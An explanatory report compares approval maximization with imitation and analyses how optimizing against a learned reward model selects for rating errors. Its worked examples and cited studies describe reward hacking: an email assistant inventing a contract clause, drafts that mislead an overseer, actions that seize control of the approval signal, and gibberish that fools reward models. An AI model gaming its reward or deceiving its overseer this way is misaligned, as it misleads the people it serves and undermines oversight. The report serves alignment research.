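# Maximizing a learned model of human approval: the search for misjudged actions, and the comparison with imitation

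## Two ways to act on a human overseer's judgment

Approval maximization and imitation are two ways to base an AI system's behavior on a human overseer's judgment. An approval maximizer predicts how highly the overseer would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. An imitator predicts what the overseer would do in its place and does that. Neither method requires anyone to write down a goal for the system, which is a large part of their appeal to researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend). Developers of chat assistants commonly combine the two by training a language model first to imitate answers that people wrote, and then to produce answers that score well on a learned model of human preferences.

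The two methods should usually recommend similar actions, since people mostly do what they would approve of. The dispute is about whether one method runs into wrong predictions more often than the other.

### The two rules

Suppose an assistant answers email for its overseer. A supplier writes that a shipment will arrive two weeks late and asks whether the order still stands. For simplicity, assume there are only three possible replies: accept the delay, accept it but ask for a discount, or cancel. From past correspondence, the assistant has learned that the overseer would accept in 60% of such cases, ask for a discount in 30% and cancel in 10%. From the overseer's past ratings, it has also learned an approval model, which predicts how highly the overseer would rate an action. The model predicts a rating of 2 for accepting, 3 for asking for a discount and 1 for cancelling.

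The approval maximizer asks for the discount, every time. Write s for the situation (the supplier's message and whatever else the assistant can see), a for an action and r(s, a) for the predicted rating. The rule is then

a* = argmaxₐ r(s, a)

where argmax picks out the action at which the rating is largest. The imitator follows a different rule,

a ~ p(a | s)

where p is the learned prediction of the overseer's behavior and the tilde means "drawn at random from". It accepts the delay six times in ten, and one time in ten it cancels the order, although that reply has the lowest predicted rating of the three.

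A real assistant has far more than three replies to choose from. The maximizer's search can include texts the overseer would never think of writing, and such a text wins if its predicted rating is above 3. The imitator's rule gives the same text a probability close to zero, and a high rating does not raise that probability because the rule does not use ratings.

Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* calls the imitator a "copycat" and defines "what the overseer would do in its place" as what the overseer would do if they operated the AI by remote control, with outputs in exactly the format the AI uses. The overseer of an email program may know things the program does not, such as what the supplier said on the phone that morning, so the imitator has to predict the overseer's reply from the information it does have. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) points out that some familiar systems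 already imitate people: translation software copies human translators, and object recognition copies the people who labeled the pictures.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the maximizing rule in *Approval directed agents* (2014). He imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate anything at that moment.

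The proposal was an alternative to giving an AI a goal. Christiano argued that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to conceal the problem from its users and may never correct it. Choosing the right goal is also very hard, because somebody has to judge outcomes, and for a powerful enough system that means judging the entire future. Rating actions is much easier for Hugh, because he judges one action at a time and nobody has to settle how Arthur should handle a situation until it arises. An assistant with the goal of cutting supply costs might threaten the late supplier. An approval-directed assistant would not make the threat if it predicted that Hugh would dislike it, even if nobody had thought to forbid threats.

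Christiano also expected mistakes in the set-up to do less damage. In his example, Hugh is apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially. The resulting agent would be lackadaisical, which Hugh would soon notice, but it would not pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values with full force.

This approach limits Arthur's ability, because he takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh. His decisions can be no better than those of the weaker of the two. At chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good. Christiano suggested several ways to raise this limit. Arthur can predict the ratings Hugh would give if he had much more time to think, and computers and assistants to help him. Hugh can also rate very small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, so that the final move results from thousands of these choices.

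The size of Hugh's ratings also matters, not just their order, because Arthur maximizes the expected rating. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by rating crossing very low when the bridge will collapse and penalizing excessive caution only slightly.

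Other researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than approved decisions. A goal is often the simplest description of what someone does, and data about cause and effect are far more plentiful than data about what Hugh likes. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano replies that Arthur can infer Hugh's goals to predict his ratings. Arthur would then treat the inferred goal as an approximation and depart from it where he predicts that Hugh would object to the result. This seems a fair answer to the worry about data, though the approach then depends entirely on how well Arthur predicts Hugh.

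### Training an agent that mostly acts unreviewed

No overseer can rate everything a busy assistant does. Steven Byrnes's *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026) guesses that useful AI labor on a large scale would involve billions or trillions of evaluations, so a learned model has to stand in for the person. Byrnes then asks what happens when the model and the person disagree.

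Christiano proposes occasional review to keep a system's predictions tied to real human judgments. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system flips a biased coin at each decision, with a chance of heads of perhaps 0.001%. It consults the human only on heads, and the human can take hours to answer. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if the coin had come up heads. The rare real answers serve as training data and give the prediction a definite target. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* applies the same method to approval. The overseer reviews a small fraction of proposed actions before the system takes them, and the system picks every action to maximize the approval it would get if that action were reviewed.

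Random review addresses a problem with ordinary training, in which a developer collects examples, trains a system on them and then deploys it. The cases the system meets in use may differ from those examples. Under random review, any case can become a training example, and the draw takes place only after the system has made its decision. Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, concludes that as long as the system cannot predict the draw, the cases it learns from cannot differ noticeably from the cases it faces. Good behavior in training then implies good behavior in use.

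That claim is about averages and is weaker for rare cases. At a review rate of 0.001%, an assistant that sends a million emails receives ten reviews. A kind of email that occurs once in a million would be reviewed about once in every hundred billion emails. Christiano expects a sophisticated predictor to need few direct reviews because it can use other information about the overseer, but he grants that a weak one may need regular input from the overseer.

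Imitators can learn in the same way. In a scheme from *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the overseer sees the supplier's message but not the assistant's draft, and writes his own reply. A second AI system then tries to tell which reply the human wrote, and the assistant is rewarded when that system guesses wrong. Christiano suggests in the same essay that maximizing suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool their user, and that imitation suits systems powerful enough to reproduce human behavior.

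### Fitting an approval model to comparisons

In language-model training, the approval model is called a reward model, and the method that uses it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the method an important tool for deploying the latest systems. The data are usually comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same message and marks the better one. The developer then uses many thousands of these choices to fit a function that gives each reply a single number.

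The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If replies i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability that a person prefers i is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

If two replies have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. In the email example, the discount request scores one point more than plain acceptance, so the model predicts that the overseer would choose it 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose. The loss is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%.

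Lambert notes that only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number.

The comparisons constrain the model's scores for replies like the ones people compared. If every pair in the data consisted of short, courteous business emails, then a forty-page reply, or one written to flatter the reader, is off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The model still scores it, and the score may be sensible, but it is an extrapolation that no human choice has directly checked. A high predicted rating can be wrong because the model mispredicts the overseer's judgment or because it correctly predicts a mistaken one.

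### Best-of-N and KL divergence

A developer with a reward model rarely searches all possible texts. The simplest practical method, best-of-N, draws N candidate replies from the base policy (the model optimization starts from, usually an imitator), scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 1, this is plain imitation. As N grows, it approaches the maximizer's rule, restricted to texts the base policy can produce. In the email example, the base policy asks for a discount 30% of the time. Best-of-10 asks for one whenever at least one of the ten drafts does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

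The customary measure of how far such selection has moved a policy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an original Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log (P(a) / Q(a))

The KL divergence is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each action has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. A policy that keeps only a fraction q of what the original would produce, without changing the proportions within it, has a divergence of log(1/q), so a policy that discards half has a divergence of 0.69 nats. KL divergence is not a true distance, as Lambert acknowledges in *Q&A 2*, because the divergence from P to Q generally differs from the divergence from Q to P, though engineers often call it "KL distance".

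For best-of-N there is a standard formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the derivation in integral form. Each reply is replaced by its percentile u when the base policy's replies are ranked by score. A single draw is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence between these two distributions is the integral of N·u^(N−1) log(N·u^(N−1)) from 0 to 1, which equals log N − (N−1)/N.

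| N | KL divergence | Comparable to keeping only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | the top 1 in 4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | the top 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | the top 1 in 22,000 |

The last row is the furthest point reached in the best-of-N experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The divergence grows by only about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in N.

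Researchers long treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound, and that it is close to the true value when the base policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice in N draws. The three-reply example is far from meeting that condition. Its true divergence at N = 10 is 1.06 nats, compared with the formula's 1.40, and it cannot exceed 1.20 however many drafts are sampled. Full emails seldom repeat word for word, so the formula should usually be close enough for them.

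The divergence does not depend on the quality of the ratings. A reward model that assigned scores at random would produce the same divergence as an excellent one, so the divergence measures the strength of the selection but does not show whether the replies improved.

Reinforcement learning, the other common method, changes the model itself so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues explain that the ideal solution multiplies each action's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the action's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1, the email assistant accepts 41% of the time, asks for a discount 56% of the time and cancels 3% of the time. With β = 0.25, it asks for the discount 96% of the time. A very large β reproduces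 the imitator and a β near zero produces the maximizer, so in practice the two rules are the two ends of a continuous range.

### The argument

An approval maximizer searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, which tends to turn up unusual actions that the approval model rates far above their true worth. An imitator proposes only actions that its overseer might plausibly take, so it does not search for actions that the model overrates. Christiano described the worry about maximization in *In defense of maximization*, which argues for the method, and the apparent safety of imitation in *Against mimicry*, which criticizes it.

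## Why choosing the highest-rated action selects for rating errors

The case against approval maximization rests on five premises:

1. The approval model makes errors.
2. Some of its errors give very high ratings to bad actions.
3. The agent can find those actions and carry them out.
4. The agent takes the highest-rated action it finds, whatever the reason for the high rating.
5. Nothing stops the action before it does harm.

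If all five hold, the agent will sometimes do harm because the model overrates a bad action, and a wider search makes this more likely.

Premise 4 restates the maximizer's rule, and its consequences follow by arithmetic. The other four premises are empirical, and some are more certain than others. Premise 1 is hardly in doubt, since any model fitted to a limited number of human judgments will be wrong somewhere. Premise 2 is a stronger claim, because a model could satisfy premise 1 with only harmless errors, such as misjudging which of two polite emails is more polite. Premise 3 depends on how widely the agent searches and what it can do. Premise 5 depends on the safeguards around the agent, and Christiano disputes it because an overseer can review actions before the agent takes them.

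"Error" means the rating minus the action's true value, which is how good the action is by the overseer's own standards, given all the relevant facts. If the email assistant's discount request is rated 3 but its true value is 2.5, the error is +0.5. This definition also covers cases where the model correctly predicts an overseer's mistake.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if the rating errors for each action average zero, the average error on the chosen action is usually positive. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. In the standard illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three ratings averages 0.85, so the agent should expect the option it picks to be worth 0.85 less than its rating.

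*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short general proof. Let k be the option with the highest rating and m the option that is truly best. By definition, k's rating is at least as high as m's, and its true value is no higher than m's. The error on k, meaning its rating minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the error on m. The identity of m does not depend on the ratings, so its error averages zero, and the average error on k must be zero or more. It is exactly zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent of one another.

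The curse weakens when the options differ a lot, because luck is then less likely to decide the winner. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recalculated the three-option case with the true values spread apart. With a separation of one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the right option 73% of the time. With a separation of three, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (Their 2006 article, which introduced the term, had put the disappointment at 0.22 for a separation of one, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

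Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, and the program keeps the one that scores best on a small set of test questions, if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored versions on 600 separate questions. With 16 questions for selection, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over the round's average was real, depending on the model and task. By the end of a run, the score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on the separate ones by 13 to 20 points. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

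These errors came largely from which questions happened to be on the test, so a longer test reduced them. An approval model can also have systematic errors, which more data of the same kind may not remove. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could raise employment above what random placement achieves. They then followed the common procedure of fitting a model to past placements, choosing the placements with the best predictions, and using a model to estimate the benefit. The estimated gain was about 60%. Bastani and colleagues also prove that false gains can persist even when the model is highly accurate on held-out data, and even when a second model trained on separate data is used for evaluation. A model's errors may be small and stable on the historical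 cases but large on the cases that the new policy favors. An approval model that predicts fresh human comparisons well could have the same fault.

### Normally distributed errors

The optimizer's curse means that the chosen action is worth less than its rating indicates. Harder selection can still improve the results, and in the simplest model it always does.

Write V for an action's true value, X for the error and U = V + X for the rating. Let V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X be normal with mean 0 and variance σ², independent of V. Then the expected true value of an action with rating u is

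E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + σ²)

This follows because V − cU is uncorrelated with U when c = 1/(1 + σ²), since the covariance of V and U is 1 and the variance of U is 1 + σ². Uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are independent, so V − cU averages zero at every rating. The expected true value at rating u is therefore cu.

If the errors have the same variance as the true values (σ² = 1), an action's true value is on average half its rating, so an action rated 4 is worth 2. The figures for best-of-N are as follows.

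| N | Mean rating of the chosen action | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The gap between the columns widens from 1.1 to 2.7, but the true value keeps rising. It rises slowly because the highest of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound to analyze best-of-N.

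Gao and colleagues apply the same formula to reward models. They point out that if independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy reward. They measured a fall in the gold reward, so their reward models must have had errors of some other kind.

An agent that knows the size of its errors can correct for them. When every rating has the same error variance, the correction divides all ratings by the same number, so the agent's choice stays the same. When the variances differ, the choice can change. An action rated 5 with an error variance of 4 has an expected true value of 1, while an action rated 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 2.4, so the agent should take the lower-rated action. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by corrected values removes the average disappointment and gives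 choices that are at least as good on average, provided the agent's assumptions about the distribution of true values and errors are right. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions, a correction of this type brought the winners' average advantage within 0.6 points of the truth, compared with 5.0 points without it. Their formula, which assumed normally distributed errors, was too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous. An approval maximizer would have the same difficulty with errors that nobody has noticed, since it cannot allow for their size.

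Limited data also puts a ceiling on what selection can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that replies have independent normal true values with standard deviation 1 and that a fraction p of all replies is relevant to any given message. After M comparisons, the average gain over the base policy cannot exceed

√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

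where K is the KL divergence in nats. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the ceiling is about 3.6 standard deviations however hard the agent selects, and ten times as much data raises it to only 4.2. In this model the comparisons carry no information about a reply that appears in none of them, so a high score for such a reply is no reason to choose it.

### One bad action in ten thousand

Now suppose the approval model rates every action at its true value, except for one in 10,000, which it rates 10 when the true value is −10. The true values of the other actions follow a standard normal distribution.

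This model would pass most accuracy tests. Across all actions, the correlation between rating and true value is 0.98. The model ranks two randomly drawn actions correctly 99.98% of the time. Best-of-N gives the following results.

| N | Chance that the bad action is among the candidates | Mean rating | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
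| 10,000 | 63% | 7.7 | −4.9 |

The search picks the bad action whenever it is among the candidates, because no ordinary action realistically scores 10. The mean true value peaks at about 2.5 near N = 250 and then falls. The mean rating keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the ratings would think the results were still improving.

An agent that takes a single draw gets the bad action once in 10,000 times, so over a million decisions it would take that action about 100 times. Best-of-1,000 would take it about 95,000 times. Both agents have the same chance of getting the bad action on each draw, so the whole difference comes from selection. This is also why we should expect an imitator to be safer, provided that it takes bad actions as often as humans do and doesn't add any of its own.

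The numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve depends mainly on how rare the bad action is and how highly it is rated. If the bad action came up once in a billion draws, best-of-10,000 would almost never include it and the mean true value would be about 3.9. Errors become a problem when the number of candidates approaches the number of draws it takes, on average, for the error to appear once, so a stronger search is exposed to rarer errors. If the bad action had a rating of 3 instead of 10, best-of-10,000 would practically never choose it, because about 13 ordinary candidates would score higher. Premise 2 therefore has to mean that some bad actions score above the best ordinary ones the agent can find. The size of the harm matters less. With a true value of 0 instead of −10, the mean at N = 10,000 would still drop, to 1.4.

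### Heavy and light tails

Whether very hard selection keeps helping depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example. Normal distributions are light-tailed, so extreme values are far rarer.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors affect optimization. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the rating as true value plus error, as above, and considers the actions rated above some threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and true values have much lighter tails, then raising the threshold eventually brings the average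 true value of these actions back to that of an unselected action. This happens because extreme errors are so much more common than extreme true values that an enormous rating is almost no evidence of a high true value. If the error is independent and has sufficiently light tails, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty does not rule out high ratings without a gain in true value. When ratings are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean rating and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy. To construct one, they move a small probability c/t onto replies rated above t and leave the rest of the policy almost unchanged. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the policy gives a very overrated reply one time in a hundred, which adds roughly 10 to its mean rating.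 As t grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero, and when true values are light-tailed, the average true value ends up no better than the base policy's. The proof shows that such policies exist but not that training would find them, and they think it more likely that ratings and divergence would grow together.

In these theorems, "catastrophic" means only that the optimization achieves nothing. The worked example above ends far below zero because its one large error falls on a harmful action. Independence rules out that pattern because it makes a large overestimate equally likely for good and bad actions.

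The reassuring results for light tails also require errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this condition. In their counterexample, true values are standard normal, and the model rates every action perfectly unless its true value lies between −1 and 1, where the rating has a normal error with variance 4. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. A very high rating still nearly always belongs to a middling action with a large positive error, because excellent actions are much rarer. The average true value of actions rated above a threshold therefore stops growing as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0. It should be 1, because the better middling actions need a smaller error to reach the threshold, but the average stops growing in either case.

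Dependence can do worse than stall the improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and found an example of the strong form. In it the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable actions and have a heavy tail, and harder selection drives the average true value to its minimum. When true values and errors are jointly normal with covariance c, and true values have variance 1, they find that the expected true value at a high threshold u is approximately

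u (1 + c) / (1 + σ² + 2c)

They assume that the errors vary less than the true values, which keeps c above −1, so the expression is positive and harder selection still helps. If the errors vary more, c can fall below −1 and selection does harm, but then the ratings correlate negatively with true value overall, which a basic accuracy test would reveal. For a model to be useful at first and harmful under hard selection, its errors must be of some less regular kind.

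Kwa and colleagues tested whether the ratings from two open reward models have heavy or light tails. A small model based on Pythia 1.4B scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and its ratings looked approximately normal, which is light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's results on random tokens were ambiguous, but its ratings of 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat also looked light-tailed. Ratings include true value and error, so this is indirect evidence that the errors are light-tailed.

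Sampling can easily miss very rare errors. A blunder that occurs once in 10,000 texts would be missing from a sample of 16,000 about 20% of the time, and one that occurs once in a million would nearly always be missing. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling rates highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary output, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean rating, with a large divergence of about 13 nats. The search did not cover every possible sequence, so it does not rule out worse cases. For these two models, the results are evidence against the heavy-tailed version of the argument, but they do not show whether the errors fall mainly on bad replies.

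### Selection without an adversary

Choosing the highest-rated action selects for rating errors even if the agent isn't trying to exploit its approval model. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate failures that need only selection from failures that need an agent with its own goals. Their "regressional" failure is the normal-error case, in which choosing high ratings also chooses errors that happen to raise the rating. In their "extremal" failure, selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as with the action rated 10 and worth −10. An "adversarial" failure requires another agent that pursues a different goal and exploits or distorts the measure to achieve it.

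Best-of-N contains no agent that tries to deceive, and the program that runs it has no information about where the ratings are wrong. An action that is adversarial in this report's sense can therefore win even though nobody designed it to deceive.

Deliberate exploitation would, though, make the bad action more frequent than the one in 10,000 assumed in the worked example. An agent that knew about the blunder could propose the bad action every time, and a search over ten candidates would then be as dangerous as a search over a million. Reinforcement learning can also raise the frequency, even if the agent doesn't know about the blunder, because training makes highly rated actions more common. Evidence that an agent means to mislead its overseer would therefore strengthen the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

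### How much a designer would have to specify

A sufficiently detailed reward function might prevent the problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information this would take. In the paper's model, the designer fixes a proxy reward for outcomes in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the behavior with the highest expected proxy reward.

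They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two reference points. The upper one is the best an agent can do with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The lower one is roughly what an expert agent achieves by maximizing an arbitrary reward function. In this model, highly competent pursuit of the wrong goal is therefore far more dangerous than incompetence. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

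The proxy reward must carry at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold. The other uses the lower reference point, which is the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary function plus half its standard deviation. With a threshold of 0.5 and a lower reference point of 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable with a chance above one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify a great many safe ones to be reasonably sure that one of them is attainable.

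The bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Independence is the assumption most open to doubt, because human values have a lot of structure and learned reward models generalize, though imperfectly. If a few principles covered most outcomes, the designer might need far less information than the theorem requires.

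Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can be useful. Under a mild condition, no matter how few bits of information the designer supplies, some proxy reward improves on uninformed behavior if a strong enough KL penalty keeps the agent close to that behavior. They call this Goldilocks' law. It fits the worked example, where choosing among 250 candidates gave better results than choosing among 10 or 10,000.

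The theorems cover reward functions that score outcomes and are fixed in advance, so they would apply to an assistant scored on the results of its work. Christiano's approval-directed agent is rated on its actions, and Marklund and colleagues put objectives that judge actions, including imitation, in a separate class. They also exclude agents whose reward function keeps changing in response to feedback, an approach they consider a promising way around the result. Christiano's random reviews supply such feedback.

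## Unusual, adversarial and persuasive actions

Premise 2 holds that some bad actions get very high ratings. The error may come from the approval model or from the overseer. In either case, the action may be very different from the training data, but an unusual action is not necessarily overrated. A safeguard against one of these problems may do nothing about another.

### Three drafts of one reply

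Take the email assistant again, and the supplier whose shipment is two weeks late. Suppose the assistant's search has produced three new drafts.

In the collection draft, the assistant offers to pay now for the finished part of the order and to send the overseer's van to fetch it. This is a good idea, but the draft is off-distribution because nobody in the office has ever written an email like it.

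In one draft email, the assistant thanks the supplier forty times but never says whether the order stands. The approval model has learned that people like courteous emails, so it predicts a very high rating, but the overseer would see at a glance that the draft is useless.

In the contract draft, the assistant claims a 30% deduction for late delivery under the contract, which has no such clause. But the email is confident and well written, and the overseer would approve it without looking up the clause.

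| Draft | Predicted rating | Overseer's rating after reading it | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gratitude | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract | 5 | 5 | −3 |

Write r for the predicted rating, h for the rating the overseer would really give after reading the draft, and V for its true value. The total error then splits into two parts:

r − V = (r − h) + (h − V)

The difference r − h is the model's error, and h − V is the overseer's. The gratitude draft's total error of 6 comes entirely from the model, while the contract draft's total error of 8 comes entirely from the overseer. The model underrates the collection draft by 1.5, so a maximizer would not choose it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates the same three quantities: the true reward, the ratings of people with limited time, and the training score that stands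 in for those ratings.

The gratitude and contract drafts are both adversarial actions, because a search found them and the model rates them far above their true worth. The contract draft is also persuasive, meaning that it would mislead the actual overseer.

More human ratings help with the gratitude draft, because the model can learn to rate such emails low once the overseer has read a few and rated them 0. But if he reads the contract draft, he gives it a 5, which confirms the model's prediction. Somebody has to check the draft against the contract to discover this error.

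Wen and colleagues consider fooling only the training score less harmful than fooling people, because people can reject an output they recognize as bad. But they can do so only if they see the output, and if reviews are as rare as Christiano suggests, the assistant could send many gratitude emails before the overseer saw one.

### Actions that would mislead the overseer

Christiano's *In defense of maximization* gives three examples of actions a maximizer might find, and in all of them the problem arises when the overseer looks at the action.

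In one case, the action is optimized so that the overseer misunderstands it and expects impossibly good consequences. For example, an email might appear to cancel the order but renew it for a year. The overseer makes the error here, so the model of his approval can still be perfectly accurate.

Another kind of action persuades by exploiting human weakness. The overseer might understand exactly what a draft proposes and still approve it because it plays on his pride as a tough negotiator. This is also the overseer's error, but he has misjudged the draft rather than misunderstood it, so a clearer explanation might not correct it.

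In the most extreme example, viewing the action compromises the overseer's computer and hands over control of the approval signal. The overseer may make no mistake. He might be horrified by the action while his computer records the highest possible rating. The scheme above covers this case only if h means the rating that reaches the training data. The case then belongs with the persuasive actions, because a model that predicts the recorded ratings perfectly would still favor the action.

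So none of the three examples depends on a flaw in the approval model. If the current model is too crude to predict which drafts would fool the overseer, a more accurate one would make the problem worse. Christiano expects that safeguards, such as help from other AI systems during review, would probably be enough.

The assistant can choose a persuasive action that the overseer never sees. It picks the contract draft because the overseer *would* approve it, and then usually sends it without review. The harm comes from the email that reaches the supplier. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano notes that the incentive to manipulate the ratings works only through what a human would see on review, not through the effects of carrying out the action. He adds that some safety researchers consider even this incentive reason enough to reject the approach.

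Evidence that training produces persuasive errors is mixed. Wen and colleagues trained language models on scores meant to resemble human judgments, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each of the models' answers was correct. After training, people accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the task, while the share of correct answers barely rose. However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs in the study's code, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. A corrected rerun of one experiment did not support the original claims. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the original study is now weak evidence that models learn to do so.

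*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, gives firmer evidence on a related point. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Additional training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different prompting by as much as 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Changing someone's political views is different from winning approval for an email, and some of these models had been trained specifically to persuade. Still, the study shows that selecting text for its effect on people can lower its accuracy, which is the mechanism behind the contract draft.

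### Unusual text and overrated text

An approval model might overrate any action unlike those in its training data. If so, any unusual action would be dangerous, including one that an agent found by accident. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They used the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark of reward-model accuracy, to score several kinds of text as answers to 100 prompts, including factual questions and requests for short stories.

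| Text | Mean score | Share scoring above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | n/a |
| Gibberish found by reinforcement learning, version 1 | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish found by reinforcement learning, version 2 | +43.78 | 100% |

Being unusual was not enough for text to earn a high score from the reward model. Random strings of tokens are about as unlike normal training data as text can be, and the model correctly scored them far below GPT-5's answers. It took a search to find the gibberish that the model overrated, which was no more meaningful than the random strings. For a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one such string consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with scraps of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

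The progress of the search supports this reading. Before training, the texts in version 2 had a mean score of −18.15, lower than random tokens, and only about 1% of them beat the GPT-5 answer. Training raised the mean by more than 60 points using only the scores. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, built on a different language model. On that reward model, random tokens averaged −7.94, GPT-5's answers +8.12, and the two versions of gibberish found by search +16.86 and +14.81.

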